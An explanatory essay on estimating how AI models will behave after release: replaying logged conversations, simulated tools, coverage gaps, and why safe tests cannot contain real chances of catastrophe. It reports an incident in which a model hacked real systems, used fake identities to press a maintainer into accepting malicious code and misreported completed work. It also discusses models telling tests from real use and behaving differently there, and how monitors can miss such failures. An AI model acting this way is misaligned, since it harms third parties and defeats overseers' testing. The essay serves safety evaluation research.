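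The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the software users get. They have since fixed this.

An unfaithful environment violates the assumption of unchanged behaviour, because the same recorded conversation leads to different responses in replay and in real use. Replaying more conversations doesn't reduce that error. If the mix of conversations has changed, reweighting can correct the error this causes, as long as the old conversations cover the new ones. The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck, and fixing only the environment will make the forecast worse.

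Using newer conversations may reduce the second error. For the median category, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI also changed its models' instructions during those periods.

### Simulating the tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, run commands or contact other computers, and the files may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses.

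OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay the last part of about 120,000 coding sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time in which it could run commands, a database of past tool responses, and a read-only connection to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared the real and simulated endings of each session and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

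A better judge might still find differences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes replays in which GPT-5.6 Sol was both the tested model and the judge. The judge chose the simulated ending 42% of the time. OpenAI reports 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra with the same judge. Some of the gap from 50% may come from the new models' style, since other models had produced the original endings.

Even a result close to 50% is weak evidence about rare misbehaviour. Astra's replays fool the judge 42.6% of the time, so the judge is right 57.4% of the time. If no judge could do better, the rate of any behaviour could still differ between replay and real use by up to 14.8 percentage points (twice 57.4, minus 100). That is far more than the 0.063% of Astra's replays in which OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour. A better check is to compare the rates themselves, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.4 replayed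 its own coding sessions. OpenAI says the rates of misbehaviour in replay and real use were similar, "just about, within error bars".

### Use in later releases

OpenAI was already replaying conversations before the study appeared. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal coding, but calls the method experimental and says that some estimates had significant biases.

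Three months later, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had changed the replay software too much. It forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference between the two models when it replayed both with the newer software. The change in measurement therefore probably explains most of the drop. The fifth step works only if the measurement method stays the same until real results arrive.

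For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both the new model and the old one, then compared the results. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels. The comparison predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work. To check the software, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 in replay with GPT-5.5 in real use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures don't include any error from changes in how people use the new model.

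The coding replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model. This confirms the prediction more directly than the replay error does, but only for internal use.

In the September replays of internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed more awareness of being evaluated, which might have made it more careful, but the reduction from Sol to Astra was about as large among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this result to support its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The system card adds that the result is a signal about internal risk and does not directly measure safety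 for outside users, whose tasks differ.

All these results come from OpenAI studying its own models with its own data. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to measure how well public data predict the behaviour of their own models.

### A public version for outside auditors

Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category.

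Auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning, and some kinds of deception are hard to identify without it. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden from the grader, but this difference could be due to chance.

An error of this size is tolerable for finding out which problems are common, but WildChat is too old to cover some current uses. Its users were talking to chatbots from 2023 and 2024 and had no reason to give them the long coding tasks that people now give to agents, so no reweighting of WildChat could represent those tasks.

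### Conditions that replay does not cover

OpenAI's own logs have gaps too. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and conversations with attached files, which the software couldn't process. All these exclusions are structural positivity violations.

A small gap in coverage can matter a lot when the rates are this low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 covered responses. If 1% of all responses involve an attached file and the model misbehaves in 1% of those, the overall rate is about 20 per 100,000, twice the forecast. Checking the forecast after release would miss this error, because Williams and colleagues excluded the same kinds of conversations from the check. OpenAI could close the gap for attachments with better software, but not the gap left by users who withhold their data.

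A second gap is that replay tests the new model's next response but not the conversation that would follow. Suppose someone describes a business idea, GPT-5.2 points out a flaw, and the person revises the plan. A new model might praise the idea instead, and the person might then ask for help resigning from their job. The logs contain no such request because GPT-5.2 never gave the answer that leads to it.

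The researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. Comparing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own, which contain GPT-5.4's earlier answers and people's reactions to them, also suggests that this gap was modest. The remaining error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. But the two models behave similarly in many categories, and a model that steers conversations in new directions could produce a larger error.

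New abilities create a third gap, because people ask for things that the old model could not do. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so replaying conversations from before ChatGPT had one, with only the tools available then, could not have revealed it. Williams and colleagues say that their results should not be taken as evidence about sudden jumps in what models can do. Once people have used a new ability, their conversations can be included in the next replay, but that is too late for testing the first model that has it before release.

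### Rare failures that replay can reach

A failure can also be missing from a replay just because it is rare. If it occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Positivity still holds here, so the developer can oversample the relevant conversations and use weights to correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues propose this for future work but have not tried it.

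Suppose the failure happens only when people ask about doses of medicine. These conversations make up 0.1% of real use, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of them, which gives one failure per 10 million conversations overall. An ordinary sample of 1 million contains about 1,000 of these conversations. The developer instead draws 500,000 of them and 500,000 others. The weights are

Conversations about doses: 0.001/0.5 = 0.002

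Other conversations: 0.999/0.5 = 1.998

About 50 of the dose conversations will now contain a failure. Each has a weight of 0.002, so together they count as 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 failures in 1 million, or one in 10 million, which is the true rate. With 50 failures, the standard error is about 14% of the estimate.

The effective sample size is misleading here. It falls from 1 million to about 500,000 even though the estimate has become far more precise. This happens because the formula doesn't account for where the failures are, and they are all in the group with small weights.

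The developer must select the conversations by content before the new model responds, and must know what share of real use they make up. Finding 500,000 of them would take about 500 million logged conversations, or fewer if the model answers each selected conversation several times. The developer also has to guess correctly where the failures are. If none of the other 500,000 conversations contains a failure, the true failure rate for such conversations could still be as high as about six per million (the 95% upper limit), or 60 times the rate measured for doses. Oversampling can therefore measure the rate of a suspected failure, but it makes the search for unsuspected ones slightly less thorough.

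## Conditions too dangerous to include in a test

OpenAI could fill some of the gaps in its replays with better software or newer logs. Testers leave other gaps on purpose because filling them would be dangerous. For example, they don't connect a model to a power grid to find out whether it would sabotage the grid. In 2026, AI safety researchers described the general problem, which they call the safe-to-dangerous shift. Real use may give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe, and a test must not, so there is always some real difference between them.

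### The argument in five premises

1. Before release, nobody knows whether the model would do serious harm if it had the chance.
2. A test must therefore limit the harm the model can do, however it behaves.
3. A useful deployment gives the model some power to act in the world, and some situations there will offer a real chance to do serious harm.
4. The model can sometimes tell a real chance from a safe imitation.
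5. Its behaviour may depend on that difference.

Test results alone therefore cannot establish how often the model would take a real opportunity to do serious harm, however many tests the developer runs.

This is a structural violation because tests must be safe, so chances to do such damage have zero probability in them. A developer can delete the formatting line, but can remove this difference only by letting the model do the damage.

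The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it allows no exceptions. In practice, a tester might accept the risk of a small loss. Tests could then include some conditions that risk minor harm, but not those that risk catastrophe.

Whether the gap matters depends on the model's observations, because the model can respond to danger only through them. The essay *Deployment Awareness* represents this with a function that assigns an observation to each situation. If every dangerous situation produced the same observation as some safe test, the model could not treat the two differently. Positivity would then hold over the model's observations, even though no test was dangerous.

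Developers can't easily check whether that is true. *Bounding eval awareness of human level AI* points out that they cannot directly measure how well a model tells tests from deployment without deploying it, and that they cannot safely deploy it until they know it isn't scheming.

### What live internet access cost

Testers can relax the safety requirement to make a test more realistic. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI gave the models open internet access, which a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

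| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases. The actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour.

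Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers similar incidents that two other testing organisations disclosed on the same day. The organisations said that some of the hacking attempts compromised other people's systems.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs, but that isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the filters were off and a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution in some runs. A live test can also change the conditions for later tests. One agent left accounts and messages on a public site that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent.

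AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. Open internet access had been standard in these tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The new controls protect the public, but they make the tests less like the conditions in which attackers and many deployed agents work.

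Later tests have had other gaps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with automated defences but no real users and no staff to respond to an attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run. It is still unknown how they would fare against human defenders, or whether they would attack a real company without permission.

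### Recognising a small part of real use

*Deployment Awareness* argues that whether a model ever recognises real use matters more than how many tests it recognises, which is the focus of most research on evaluation awareness.

Suppose one model recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise one. In 1,000 tests it misbehaves about ten times, so the developer finds out. Another model never recognises a test, but it misbehaves only when it is confident that its situation is real. That happens in 1% of deployment and never in tests, so this model passes all 1,000 tests.

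A model that recognises real use with certainty is harder to catch than one that recognises some tests, because its certainty requires an observation that no test produces, which violates positivity. Recognising some tests doesn't violate positivity as long as the other tests cover deployment.

The measurements on GPT-5.2 mostly concern whether the model recognizes tests, so they provide little evidence about whether 1% of real conversations contain something that no test could imitate. Such a small share could easily go unnoticed in the overall rates for replayed and real conversations.

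If developers keep correcting the failures they see in tests, the remaining failures will tend to occur in conditions the tests don't cover, even if the model plans none of this. *Deployment Awareness* compares this to weeds that evolve to look like crops. The essay makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment on how often current models recognise real use with this kind of confidence.

### A small share of a very large number

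If tests cover 99% of deployment, the worst-case bounds limit the error in the average failure rate to at most one percentage point. But a service with 100 million interactions a day has a million of them in the uncovered 1%, and the model could fail in all of them.

| Uncovered share of deployment | Largest error in the average failure rate | Most uncovered failures in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 percentage point | 1,000,000 |
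| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 points | 10 |

Real chances to cause a catastrophe presumably arise in far fewer than 1% of interactions. If they arise once in 10 million, as in the bottom row, the model would encounter ten a day, or 3,650 a year. Even if it caused a catastrophe every time, the average failure rate would hardly change, because the average counts a wrong date and a catastrophe as one failure each. A developer who cares about catastrophes therefore has to estimate their rate separately.

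Suppose the developer wants the expected number of catastrophes in a year to be at most 0.01. The model may then cause a catastrophe in no more than one in 365,000 of its opportunities to cause one. To establish this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 1.1 million independent tests without a failure, and those tests would have to be equivalent to real opportunities.

### Safer versions of the same choice

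A tester can give the model a simulated version of the dangerous choice, where the model's actions can't hurt anyone. Let g be how often the model makes the harmful choice in the simulation, and f how often it would do so when the danger is real. Because the test doesn't cover the real danger, the tester can't measure f directly and has to assume something about how it relates to g.

The assumption depends on the result. Harmful behaviour in the imitation is evidence of danger if the model is no more careful when the harm is real (f ≥ g). Good behaviour is evidence of safety if the model is no less careful when the harm is real (f ≤ g). Someone can reasonably believe one of these about a given model and not the other.

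AISI's researchers recreated the July incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. The conclusion happened to be true in the recreation, but it had been false in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in simulations as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions that the setting may be simulated. This seems right for Mythos 5, because it had already acted the same way towards real people.

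Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models showed far less of this behaviour, but not on why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

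### Many related conditions

A developer might instead test a model in a wide range of situations and argue that good behaviour in all of them will carry over to the dangerous one. People judge each other this way, as when an employer gives someone the keys to the safe, usually without first seeing how they behave when alone with it.

*Bounding eval awareness* describes a case where tests need not cover every kind of deployment. If the model has no information about which kinds the tests cover, the choice is effectively random with respect to the model. Suppose the model misbehaves in exactly one of 21 kinds of situation, and the tester leaves one kind out at random. The chance that the tester left out the bad one is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

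However, testers leave these situations out because they are dangerous, not at random. If the model misbehaves only when it could do catastrophic harm, the tests will certainly miss the situations that matter. The reply therefore assumes that real danger affects behaviour no differently from any other variation between situations. Testers can partly check this by holding back whole kinds of test and seeing whether results from the others predict them, but they can only do so with tests that are safe enough to run.

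The assumption is more plausible for accidents than for deliberate misbehaviour. A model that deletes files carelessly in a hundred test environments will probably be careless in real ones, and a model that is careful in tests has little reason to become careless in deployment. But a model that behaves well in order to pass tests has a reason to behave differently once deployed.

### Widening use in steps

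Developers can also release a model to a few users, monitor what it does, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. The evidence then comes from deployment, so each step covers conditions that no test could include. They can also withhold powers that the tests did not cover, such as the ability to move money. The conditions involving those powers then have zero probability in deployment, so positivity holds again, but the product is less useful.

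Small releases contain few rare events. If a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe arises once in 10 million interactions, a week-long trial with a million interactions a day has about a 50% chance of containing none. Full deployment, at 100 million interactions a day, would produce about ten on the first day.

Instead of covering these conditions before release, the developer assumes that early failures will be small enough to survive, that monitors will notice them, and that behaviour at one step predicts behaviour at the next. Noticing a failure quickly is not enough if the harm is irreversible, and AISI's incident is mixed evidence on how well monitoring works. Its staff responded within minutes of the alert, but some of the actions had happened up to three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

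Behaviour at one step can also fail to predict behaviour at the next if wider use brings new opportunities. A model with a hundred users has no chance to disrupt a national payment system, so a hundred weeks of good behaviour at that scale are hardly better evidence than one week about whether it would do so given the chance.

### Whether models will find the difference, or use it

This whole argument is weak for a model that behaves the same whether or not the danger is real. The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes an experiment in which AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before.

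The model may not have believed the edits, given how often it concluded that targets were simulated. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. For such a model, a safe test is a good guide to real behaviour, and here it indicates that the model is dangerous. The finding can't be carried over to a model that behaves well in tests, since its good behaviour might depend on the difference between tests and real situations.

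Other models may be unable to find the difference at all. *Bounding eval awareness* proposes checking this with people, since letting an untrusted model explore a dangerous environment would defeat the purpose. Human experts try to tell whether they are working in an environment that resembles a test or one with real powers, such as internet access and the ability to run jobs on a computing cluster. The developer then trains a classifier on records of their sessions, because language models can pick up clues in text that people miss. If both the experts and the classifier fail, a model of roughly expert ability would probably fail too.

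The method assumes that the experts and their classifier are at least as good as the model at finding clues, and that the environments resemble the ones the model will meet. The proposal acknowledges that a model might use faint clues in the text to decide where to look next, while the classifier only has access to the places where people chose to look. The method is also expensive, isn't meant for models well beyond human experts, and, according to the proposal, would not be enough to rule out scheming.

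A reader commented on the proposal that a model might wait for a single situation that nobody could have faked, and that deployment could present a billion situations. Suppose the developer solved every other problem and drew 10,000 tests from exactly the same distribution as deployment. If there were 100 million interactions on the first day, the chance that the tests would include the most convincing situation is about one in 10,000.
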